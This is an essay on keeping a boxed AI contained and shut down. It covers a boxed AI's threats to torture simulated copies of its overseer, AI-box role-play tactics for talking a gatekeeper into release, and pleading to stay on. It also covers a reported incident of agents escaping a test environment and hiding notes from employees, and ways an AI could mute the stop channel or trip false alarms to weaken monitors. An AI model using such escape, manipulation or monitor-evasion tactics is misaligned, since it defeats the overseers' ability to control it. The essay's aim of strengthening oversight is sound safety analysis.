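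If Dave cares equally about everyone, copies included, his chance of being a copy doesn't affect the calculation. The copies think as he does, so if he refuses, they all refuse. Given the 1 in 1,000 credence, the expected number of copies tortured if he refuses is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. If release would kill all eight billion people on Earth, refusing is better unless torturing one copy is as bad as eight million deaths. If release has only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the threshold is 800,000 deaths.

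Large numbers can still distort this calculation. If the AI claims a trillion copies and Dave's credence stays at 1 in 1,000, the threshold in the case of certain extinction falls to eight deaths, and a compassionate overseer might give in. But release would not make the copies safe. An AI willing to torture a trillion people to get out of its box could make many more copies once it was free, with far more computers to run them on.

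An overseer who cares about the copies has reason to stop the machine quickly, because doing so ends any torture in progress. But if the copies are conscious, powering off also ends their lives. Chalmers raises a similar objection to switching off a simulated world. Pausing the machine stops the torture and preserves the copies, so it is the better choice if the operators can do it as quickly.

In the third approach, Dave asks which rule he would want everyone who reasons as he does to follow. The rule affects whether the AI makes the threat at all, which is also a reason to refuse blackmail in general. If Dave's rule is to switch the AI off, an AI that can simulate him accurately enough to make the threat frightening can also predict that the threat will fail.

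| Basis for the decision | Releasing | Refusing, with the AI left running | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring only about oneself | Attractive to someone who thinks he is probably a copy and trusts the AI to spare him | Exposes a copy to torture and the original to further threats | Protects the original; a copy's switch does nothing |
| Caring about all copies | Better only if the expected torture outweighs the harm of release | Lets any torture continue | Ends any torture in progress, but also ends the copies unless the operators can preserve them |
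| One rule for all who reason alike | Rewards the threat | Gives the AI nothing, but costs it nothing to try | Removes the motive of an AI that can predict the overseer |

If a copy who already exists follows the rule, the AI may torture him, and nothing he does will affect whether it made the threat. Schwarz's objection to refusing blackmail once deterrence has failed would apply here too. The case for the rule is stronger if Dave cares about other people, because the real overseer will probably do whatever the copy does.

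Elga noted that if indifference is correct, Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. The defence force could have answered with thousands of brains, and Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". Dave could try a gentler version by promising that a trustworthy AI will one day run a billion copies of him and reward those who switch the machine off. If he kept the promise, copies awaiting a reward would outnumber a million awaiting torture by a thousand to one. But he would need someone to build that AI. The boxed AI could also always claim a larger number, which would not matter if Dave followed a fixed rule of switching it off.

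### Could the AI do it?

Torturing a million copies for a thousand years each would take a billion years on a computer that could simulate only one person at normal speed. But the AI needs much less computation to make Dave doubt who he is. A million copies that each relive five minutes have about nine and a half years of experience between them, roughly a hundred million times less. A limit on computing power therefore rules out the full torture long before it rules out the copies. It also limits the number of copies. If the AI has time for only a thousand, the self-indication figure falls from 99.9% to 50%, while the self-sampling figure stays at about 0.1%.

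Dave may know that the machine is too weak to simulate a person. Elga's account of duplicates suggests that even a copy could trust this memory, because a duplicate's memories can be accurate about what happened to the original and wrong only about who experienced it. Suppose Dave remembers installing a computer far too weak to simulate a person. If he were an accurate copy running on that computer, it would be too weak to run him, which is impossible, so he is not an accurate copy made by that machine. A laboratory that limits a boxed AI's hardware, and tells its overseers the limit, gives them a good reason to dismiss the threat.

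The AI would also need enough information about the overseer to make a copy. Someone who types 40 words a minute sends about 14,000 characters an hour, while a human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which analyses a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices, calls the difficulties of closely simulating a person's thoughts almost certainly insurmountable. An AI trained on an overseer's emails and recordings would have more information than one that had only the conversation, but still far less than a brain scan would provide.

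The AI may not need an accurate copy of Dave, since it could invent a person with a plausible past, a laboratory job and a terminal, who would have no real Dave to compare himself with. Elga's principle would not apply to this person, because it covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable. Adlam gives a similar example, in which two copies of a woman wake with differently coloured hair and one has sore eyes from the dye. She can ask which dye stings, which is an ordinary question about what the world is like. An invented Dave likewise wonders what kind of world he lives in, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give very little credence to worlds in which one's memories are mostly false. Self-indication is less reassuring, since even rough copies add to the number of possible observers who might have Dave's experiences.

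Dave knows that he is conscious, so if simulated people are not, he must be the original, and the AI has nobody to torture. Mere doubt that they are conscious is less reassuring. If he thinks there is an even chance that the copies would be conscious, his chance of being a copy halves to 0.05% under self-sampling but falls only to 99.8% under self-indication. The self-indication figure would fall more if identical simulations shared a single consciousness. *When to take one box, when to take two* considers two computers that run the same AI in identical environments, and leaves open whether there would be two conscious beings or one. If a million identical copies of Dave count as one person, even self-indication gives him only about a 0.1% chance of being a copy. The AI could respond by making each copy slightly different in a way the copy would not notice.

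The weakest premise is that the AI is telling the truth. Dr. Evil's enemies never lie, but Dave has no such assurance about the AI. The AI gains if Dave believes the copies exist, whether or not they do, so a bluff would serve it just as well and take almost no effort. Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI that is trustworthy by design. Such an AI would not bluff, but Dave would then know that he was being asked to release something willing to torture millions of people.

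An AI with real copies of the overseer could still test arguments on them until one persuaded a copy to release it, then use that argument on the real overseer. This is a more serious danger than the threat of torture, because the overseer might notice nothing unusual. If the overseer always shuts the AI down when threatened, accurate copies would have shown the AI that the threat fails, so receiving the threat gives him another reason to doubt it.

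## What the AI-box role-plays show about refusing and switching off

A boxed AI could say many things to its overseer besides threatening torture. In 2002 Yudkowsky used role-plays to challenge people who were sure that nothing an AI said could make them release it. He played the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 to keep the AI in. The players agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to reveal nothing about the conversation except its outcome. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

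Yudkowsky meant the games to settle the dispute in his dialogue about a boxed AI. Two people in a chat cannot directly test whether a superhuman AI could talk its way out, since neither is superhuman, but they can test one side's claim that no argument could change their minds. If an ordinary person can persuade the gatekeeper, a far more intelligent AI presumably could too.

### The protocol

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate without ethical restraint, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does an indirect escape, such as persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a nanotechnology device or allow limited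 internet access. A real AI could use either to escape, so this rule makes the game harder for the AI player than real confinement would be for an AI.

The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI until the agreed minimum time is up. They may resist in any way they like, including bad arguments, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but they may not switch the AI off before then. The protocol specifically rules out arranging for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. During the minimum time, the AI can lose only if the AI player concedes.

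Other rules prevent stalling. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. The AI player also dictates the results of any test, including an inspection of the AI's source code, and decides how the AI came to exist. The gatekeeper therefore can't say that the cure killed the patients, but can say they don't care about the cure and still refuse.

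The role-play has one gatekeeper, who has the power and the right to release the AI. The gatekeeper can ask the AI to answer objections from imaginary friends, but can't consult real ones or make it convince a committee. Yudkowsky suggested that others try a version with a committee, and another in which a third party judges whether the AI has escaped through a Trojan horse.

Yudkowsky says he followed the protocol's rules for the AI player in both 2002 games, but he had not yet thought of the rules for the gatekeeper. No agreed rule therefore stopped Russell or McFadzean from announcing that they had destroyed the AI, although they would still have had to talk to Yudkowsky for two hours. Because the conversations were kept secret, only the players know whether either gatekeeper tried this.

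### What a release shows

A gatekeeper who releases the AI under the full protocol had resolved to refuse and only needed to keep refusing, but chose to release it after a long conversation with another person. This shows that the gatekeeper's confidence in their own resolve was misplaced. It doesn't show that they would have released a real AI, because they knew they were talking to a person and that nobody would be harmed.

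The role-plays show even less about a policy of immediate shutdown. The protocol forbids that policy and gives nobody an off switch, so the games cannot show that off switches fail. Of the four conditions for a reliable shutdown, the games are relevant to whether the overseer decides in time, and the rules prevent that for the first two hours. An overseer who stops the system at the first argument for release has to withstand one such argument, not two hours of them. The two-hour rule suits Yudkowsky's question, because a gatekeeper who ends the conversation never finds out what the AI would have said.

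A win for the gatekeeper doesn't show that people would use the switch either, because the gatekeeper wins by leaving the AI confined and running. People could find that easy and still be unable to bring themselves to destroy it. Researchers have studied this reluctance directly by asking people to switch off pleading robots.

AI players have also tried to exploit the gatekeeper's duty to keep talking. A player called Double described one attempt in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, posted in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Double opened by threatening that a program would send the gatekeeper the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, for two and a half hours, and that only the phrase "I let it out" would stop it. The program did not exist, and the threat relied entirely on the gatekeeper's obligation to read everything. The gatekeeper replied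 "Acknowledged", and Double eventually gave up. The gatekeeper guessed that the same threat would have worked on 15% of LessWrong's users. When a reader objected that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down, Double agreed.

A commenter on Double's earlier call for players, *AI box experiment are people still interested*, had noticed the same problem. If an AI is so horrible that nobody can bear to talk to it, people in the real world should shut it down, and humanity loses little. But the rules Double was using would count the gatekeeper's departure as a win for the AI.

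The rule that lets the AI player skip a week matters too. In 2013 a gatekeeper called SoundLogic released an AI played by someone known as Tuxedage, who reported the game in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Readers asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic said no, and compared the experience to a phase of wanting to let the AI out that had lasted quite a while. If this kind of persuasion wears off, a laboratory could protect itself by making every release wait several days, but in the game the AI player can skip that wait.

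### The later games

People began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. He played three games on these terms, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses as the AI by the end of 2013. After two losses that September, his record was one win in four games, so the total implies two later wins. His reports of the earlier games don't cover how he won those two. His rules were stricter than Yudkowsky's and barred gatekeepers from typing "k" after every message or browsing other websites during the game.

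| Person playing the AI | Games | Releases | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20, payable to the gatekeeper for holding out |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars, payable to Yudkowsky for a release |
| Tuxedage, to the end of 2013 | 6 | 3 | Up to $750, payable to Tuxedage or a charity |
| Double, 2022 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ra, about 2024 | 1 | 1 | None |

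*AI Box Experiment Update #3*, by Tuxedage, describes two losses that are informative because the gatekeepers explained how they felt. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had asked for a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide what was true in the story. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died every day he kept it confined, he could reply that nobody died in the story's world. He held out for two and a half hours but said he came close to losing. He concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade him was "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

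The second gatekeeper, who was anonymous, lasted five hours, partly by deceiving Tuxedage in turn, and also reported a narrow escape. But both gatekeepers had paid $300 for the experience, and Tuxedage wondered whether paying so much had inclined them to find him impressive. His forecasts were poor. He put his chance of winning at 90% against Alexei, before they changed the rules, and at 85% against the other player. If those figures had been right, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both games.

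The results also depend on who plays. Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and could not imagine it persuading them. Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders. LessWrong's *AI boxing containment* says that Justin Corwin played 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Many, but not all, released him. This avoids relying on volunteers who seek out the game, but people who agree to a stranger's odd request may be unusually obliging.

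Players also choose which games to report. In about 2024 a software engineer who writes as Datawitch published *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, about a game against a housemate called Ra. They were supposed to announce the game on the forum beforehand but did not. One reader replied that he had once won as the gatekeeper but had not reported it because the result seemed too predictable. He suspected that others had done the same. If he is right, surprising releases are overrepresented in the published reports.

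Because the conversations are kept secret, outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Another reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might accept a private bribe, or might release the AI to make others take the danger more seriously. He proposed that a trusted third party read the conversation and report only whether anything like this had happened. Datawitch still defended the secrecy, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if the participants hadn't expected it to stay private.

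Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy was that people who knew what had happened would say it would never have worked on them. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) publicly describes a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. One reader responded that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he had been worried that the AI was hostile, though he still thought the game showed what would happen with a real boxed AI. His first reaction may have been overconfidence or a fair criticism of a gatekeeper who gave in too easily. Readers need to see the conversation to argue about which it was.

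It is hard to tell how much the small stakes affected the results. Yudkowsky did worse when gatekeepers had more to lose, but five games are too few to establish a pattern. Even if the stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeeper who released him in one of the higher-stakes games said afterwards that he still supported boxing, and that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he was interested in Yudkowsky's methods.

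A real overseer would have far more to lose from releasing the AI than any player, and also more to gain, since the AI might be able to cure diseases or earn its developer a fortune. Datawitch adds that the game is easier for the gatekeeper because it lasts two hours rather than a whole career, and the opponent is only human. Several of Datawitch's readers were confident enough to offer bets. One would put up $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him release the AI. An AI player with better than a one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit on average, but the reader predicted that no one would accept.

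Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are good evidence that some people overestimate their ability to refuse, since even the gatekeepers who won often said they had done so. But a laboratory can't use them to estimate how often its overseers would give in.

### The gatekeeper who can type "AI DESTROYED"

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a harder version, in which the gatekeeper can switch the AI off and win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED". The gatekeeper has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence and send it before the gatekeeper can type anything. *AI box*, a long discussion on LessWrong, was an attempt to find a way for the AI to survive this version. Yudkowsky had not played it, but thought that with large enough stakes he would have a decent chance against someone who believed they could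 keep a superhuman AI in a box.

An AI seeking release only has to make the gatekeeper want to read a second message, because each further message is another chance to delay the shutdown. One prospective gatekeeper thought that if they lost, it would be out of curiosity about what their opponent would come up with next, but that they would be more likely to indulge this curiosity in a game they could accept losing than with a real superhuman AI.

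Readers of *AI box* tried opening lines on each other. A plea in the voice of a frightened child failed, and one reader found it so eerie that he would have destroyed the AI immediately. A claim that Google had probably built a hostile AI worked better. Its first reader started to analyse it and then noticed, with some embarrassment, that the AI was still running.

The most tempting AI seemed only to be passing on as much useful information as it could before it was destroyed. One reader could find no fault with it and had not yet destroyed it, though he did not intend to let it out. Another destroyed it at once, because even considering advice from a possibly hostile superintelligence was risky. Like the quiet AI in the treacherous turn scenario, it made no threats and asked for nothing.

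One reader suggested that the AI, instead of arguing, could send the chat program's command for silencing everyone but the channel's operator, so the gatekeeper's words would never appear. Another reader replied that the gatekeeper could still leave with "AI DESTROYED" as a parting message, but a quick test suggested that the program would block that too. An overseer's stop command should therefore not travel through a channel that the AI controls.

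These exchanges are weaker evidence than the games because the readers had time to compose a witty reply and knew that other people had invented the lines they were judging. One reader warned that hindsight was making everybody too sure they would have typed the words.

One reader suggested that the gatekeeper could avoid all these temptations with a script that answers any message with "AI DESTROYED". But someone who intends to run that script has no reason to build the AI. Chalmers similarly objected that a perfectly confined AI would be useless because nobody could observe it. The variant hides this problem because the gatekeeper gains nothing by listening. A real overseer listens because the AI's answers are valuable, and each valuable answer is a reason to delay switching it off.

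How long to listen depends on what the answers are worth. Suppose each message is worth *b* to the overseer and has a chance *r* of talking them into a release that would cost *L*. Reading the next message is worthwhile only if

*b* > *rL*

If a release would do a million times as much harm as a typical message does good, *r* has to be below one in a million. The risk also grows with each message read. With *r* at one in a thousand, an overseer who reads a thousand messages has a 63% chance of giving in at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.632).

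An overseer can reduce *r* and still use the AI's work by reading its answers to set questions and stopping it as soon as it argues for its release. Yudkowsky's protocol rules out this policy, and a gatekeeper who types "AI DESTROYED" at the first message ends the exchange before the policy can be used. The policy protects the overseer from a two-hour open appeal, but not from persuasion hidden in useful answers.

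Another reader proposed a contest that would come closer to testing it. The AI can type as many dollar signs as it likes, and they count as the gatekeeper's earnings. A gatekeeper who releases the AI loses, and among those who destroy it, the one with the highest earnings wins. Gatekeepers would then have a reason to keep listening, but also to destroy the AI before it persuades them to release it.

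### Language models as persuaders

No study published since 2024 appears to have a language model play the boxed AI against human gatekeepers. The closest evidence concerns persuasion on other subjects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

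An AI player today might therefore do better than Yudkowsky or Tuxedage did. But changing someone's opinion on a policy, or getting them to give to a good cause, is very different from getting them to do the one thing they have promised not to do. Hackenburg and colleagues also attributed the advantage to how quickly AI can supply large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If this carries over to a boxed AI, a laboratory could make it less persuasive by slowing and shortening its replies.

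Persuasion also requires an audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finds no evidence of this in the wider world. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests a reason. Some of the experiment's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

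The one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Kalla concludes that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone to have one.

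Yudkowsky's protocol requires the gatekeeper to take part for at least two hours. An overseer who can end the conversation has some of the protection ordinary chatbot users have, but less, because reading what the AI writes is part of the job.

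## Why people hesitate to switch a system off

If an overseer waits too long to switch off a dangerous system, it keeps running, just as it would if the switch were broken. The AI-box games can't show how often this would happen, because their usual rules gave the gatekeeper no off switch. Researchers who study robots have come closer to testing it by asking people to switch off a machine that pleads with them.

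### Robots that ask to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes as partners with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. For each participant, the robot made either clever or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy. Participants knew from the instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. Nobody pressed the participants further, so they could have left it on.

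All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Those who had played with the clever, agreeable robot took 34.5 seconds on average, against 11.8 seconds for those with the unhelpful, disagreeable one. Turning the dial took only a second or two of that time. The four groups had 8 to 11 people each, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care in interpreting the results. Every robot begged, so the experiment can't show what effect the begging had.

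Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, varied whether a robot pleaded to be left on. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that was either chatty or businesslike. A voice on a loudspeaker then said they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and asked them not to.

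Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot pleaded with them left it on (30%), compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent (2%). Among those who did switch it off, the plea roughly doubled the average wait, from 4.7 to 10 seconds. People waited longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because the outburst clashed with their earlier impression of it. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. A few said they had a free choice, hoped to go on talking to it or feared doing something wrong. People with very negative attitudes to robots waited about as long whether or not the robot pleaded.

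Nobody refused an order to switch the robot off in the first experiment, but almost a third of those who heard the robot plead in the second chose to leave it on when told they could switch it off. The robots and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only rough. But Horstmann and colleagues cite another experiment in which every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. A laboratory should probably tell its overseers when they must stop a system, not just that they may. It should also let them practise, because about half of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed the experimenter's help.

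A toy-like robot is a poor stand-in for a confined AI. The participants had no reason to think it dangerous and harmed nobody by leaving it on, whereas an overseer who has just read a threat has a strong reason to act. A text terminal also lacks the face and voice that probably made people reluctant to switch the robots off. But Nao had only one scripted line, while a language model can answer each doubt as it comes up and offer something valuable in return for being left on. A delay of half a minute matters only if the AI can do something serious in that time.

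### What longer conversations can do

Experiments show that language models can persuade people in real conversations, though the experiments covered politics, money and health rather than shutdown. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Leading models of the time moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which is another reason to restrict a confined AI's replies.

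Switching off a system is an action, so evidence about how AI changes behaviour is more relevant here than evidence about how it changes opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so an overseer who is already inclined to keep a system running may be the easiest to persuade. However, signing a petition takes little effort and breaks no rule, so the results may not apply to an overseer who would have to break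 a rule to keep a system running.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs and behaviour in experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a laboratory that counts such tactics in an AI's messages could misjudge which conversations are dangerous.

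Studies comparing AI with human persuaders have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied widely between the studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. In later experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters.

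Warning people about AI persuasion makes them less susceptible to it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Adding which side the model would argue for made no significant difference, so a laboratory could warn its overseers without knowing which side an AI will argue for. But learning to spot the tactics may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped them recognise it, but did not help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. It also cites evidence that people are more likely to disregard warnings that interrupt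 another task. An overseer in the middle of a long exchange may therefore ignore an alert that would have worked during a break.

None of these studies gave people a stop button and a fixed rule for using it, or trained them to deal with an AI arguing for its own survival. An average shift of ten points on an opinion scale also doesn't show how many people would break a rule. Trained overseers might resemble the people with stronger prior views in the experiment on hidden persuasion. Kalla reports that the single open conversation moved those people somewhat less, if anything, though this depended on the method of analysis.

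### Cost, competition and false alarms

An overseer may also hesitate without any persuasion, because stopping a valuable system is expensive. Suppose a pause costs a developer $10 million and might prevent $10 billion of harm. Pausing is worthwhile once the chance of that harm exceeds 0.1%. But if the developer would bear only 1% of the harm, pausing makes financial sense for it only when the chance exceeds 10%. Competition raises the threshold further, since rivals make progress while the system is off.

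In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, considers a local cutoff switch technically trivial, since an operator can simply unplug a cable. But he says that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage.

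The events of summer 2026 partly support his view. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, teams at OpenAI had seen misaligned activity by AI agents in late May and failed to raise the alarm. Employees also failed to notice some of what the agents were doing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had left each other notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about.

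After the breach, and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry, and the heads of rival companies quickly backed him. OpenAI's chief scientist had already asked for ways to coordinate such pauses between companies. A company that pauses loses much less ground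 if its rivals pause too.

An individual who expects blame for a false alarm will also want to wait for more information before shutting a system down. Colleagues can see the work lost in a needless shutdown and who caused it, but they may never see the disaster that a necessary one prevented. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, points out in Hall's article that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

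### Attachment and doubts about harm

People were slowest to switch off the helpful, pleasant robot, and developers try to give every assistant those qualities. But people sometimes take a system down despite their attachment to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. An employee who posts as roon, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, called the model a "well loved system" that the company had taken down at the expense of its own progress. OpenAI later restored limited access, so its staff did not have to give the model up permanently.

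An overseer may also wonder whether shutdown harms the AI. Anthropic, which bans extreme cruelty towards its models, has said it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026) reports that he also considers protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

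Even someone who shares Anthropic's uncertainty can pause a system, since it can resume later. Suleyman's objection matters more for what the overseer may hear before switching the system off. A model that has learned to value its own welfare can make a sincere-sounding plea, and pleas worked on almost a third of the people who heard one from a Nao robot. A laboratory could weaken such pleas by promising in advance to keep the model's files after any emergency stop, so the overseer would not have to decide under pressure whether the model is conscious.

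### Rules that make stopping the default

OpenAI's new procedure is meant to settle the decision in advance. The company aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. People who are unsure should therefore stop the system, which they would probably leave running without such a rule.

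The procedure can take an hour and still depends on people following it. They might dismiss an alert as false too readily, especially late at night or when the run is important. With OpenAI's current monitoring, an hour would have been fast enough in July. The company says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

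Nitzberg suggests a stricter default, in which data-centre chips run only while a message from the authorities arrives every minute. Hesitating to send the message would then stop the system. But if operators automate the message, or send it out of habit, the system will keep running as before.

Adding people can help if the rules for releasing and stopping differ. Suppose each of three overseers, deciding alone, has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous AI, a 70% chance of stopping it in time and a 2% chance of stopping a harmless one. If they decide independently, the results are:

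| Rule | Releases a dangerous AI | Stops it in time | Stops a harmless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 70% | 2% |
| Any two of three decide | 2.8% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree to release; any one can stop | 0.1% | 97.3% | 5.9% |

The last rule is by far the safest, but it causes nearly three times as many needless stops as having one overseer. The figures are optimistic because people who read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 5% chance that the AI finds an argument that persuades all three, requiring unanimity can't bring the chance of release below 5%. At least one overseer should therefore judge the AI by its actions and never read its messages. Each overseer may also wait for another to press the button, so the laboratory has to make clear that each of them is responsible for pressing it. Restarting should also require everyone's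 agreement. Otherwise, an AI that one overseer has stopped would only have to persuade another to turn it back on.

### How sensitive should an automatic trigger be?

An automatic trigger avoids hesitation caused by an operator's pity for the AI or worry about their career. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", though for now people make the final check. The main difficulty with an automatic trigger is detection. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

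Developers can usually make a trigger catch more by making it more sensitive, but it will then also stop more harmless work. Suppose an AI works through 10,000 sessions, of which ten contain a real threat, and the developer can choose among three settings:

| Setting | Real threats caught | Harmless sessions stopped | Share of shutdowns that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 60%, stops 0.1% of harmless sessions | 6 of 10 | about 10 | 38% |
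| Medium: catches 80%, stops 1% | 8 of 10 | about 100 | 7% |
| High: catches 90%, stops 5% | 9 of 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Moving from low to medium catches two more threats but causes 90 more needless shutdowns, or 45 for each threat. Moving from medium to high catches only one more threat and causes 400 more needless shutdowns. If a needless shutdown is a short pause that wastes $1,000 of work, the high setting is worth using when a missed threat would do more than $400,000 of damage. If each needless shutdown costs $1 million, the damage has to exceed $400 million. A developer that lowers the cost of its pauses can therefore justify a more sensitive trigger.

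Even at the medium setting, more than nine in ten shutdowns are unnecessary. People who review them will get used to finding nothing wrong, and may restart the system without looking closely or ask for a less sensitive trigger. An AI could deliberately set off false alarms to get people to make the trigger less sensitive.

A second check improves the trade-off. OpenAI's monitoring uses simple detectors that run constantly and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Suppose the trigger at the high setting only pauses the AI, and a second check then clears 90% of the false alarms while wrongly clearing 5% of the real ones. The developer would catch between eight and nine threats with about 50 lasting shutdowns of harmless sessions, and both figures are better than at the medium setting. It would still have to accept about 500 brief pauses. The gain also depends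 on the two checks making different mistakes, and an AI that can hide what it is doing from the first may also deceive the second.

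## When an AI has reason to accept being switched off

Firm rules and sensitive triggers govern when people shut an AI down, but an AI that does better by staying on has an incentive to undermine both.

Incentives matter much less when the AI cannot affect the decision. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent it, so people alone decide whether it shuts down. ("Know" can be read here as describing how a system acts, whatever goes on inside it.) *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists ignorance among the ways to keep an AI from resisting shutdown.

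A boxed AI has fewer options than one with free use of the internet, but more than MuZero. It cannot cut the wire to the switch, but it can influence the person who controls the switch by talking to them. Thornley's list of ways to keep people from pressing a shutdown button includes misleading arguments, promises and threats, all of which the AI can make through a text terminal.

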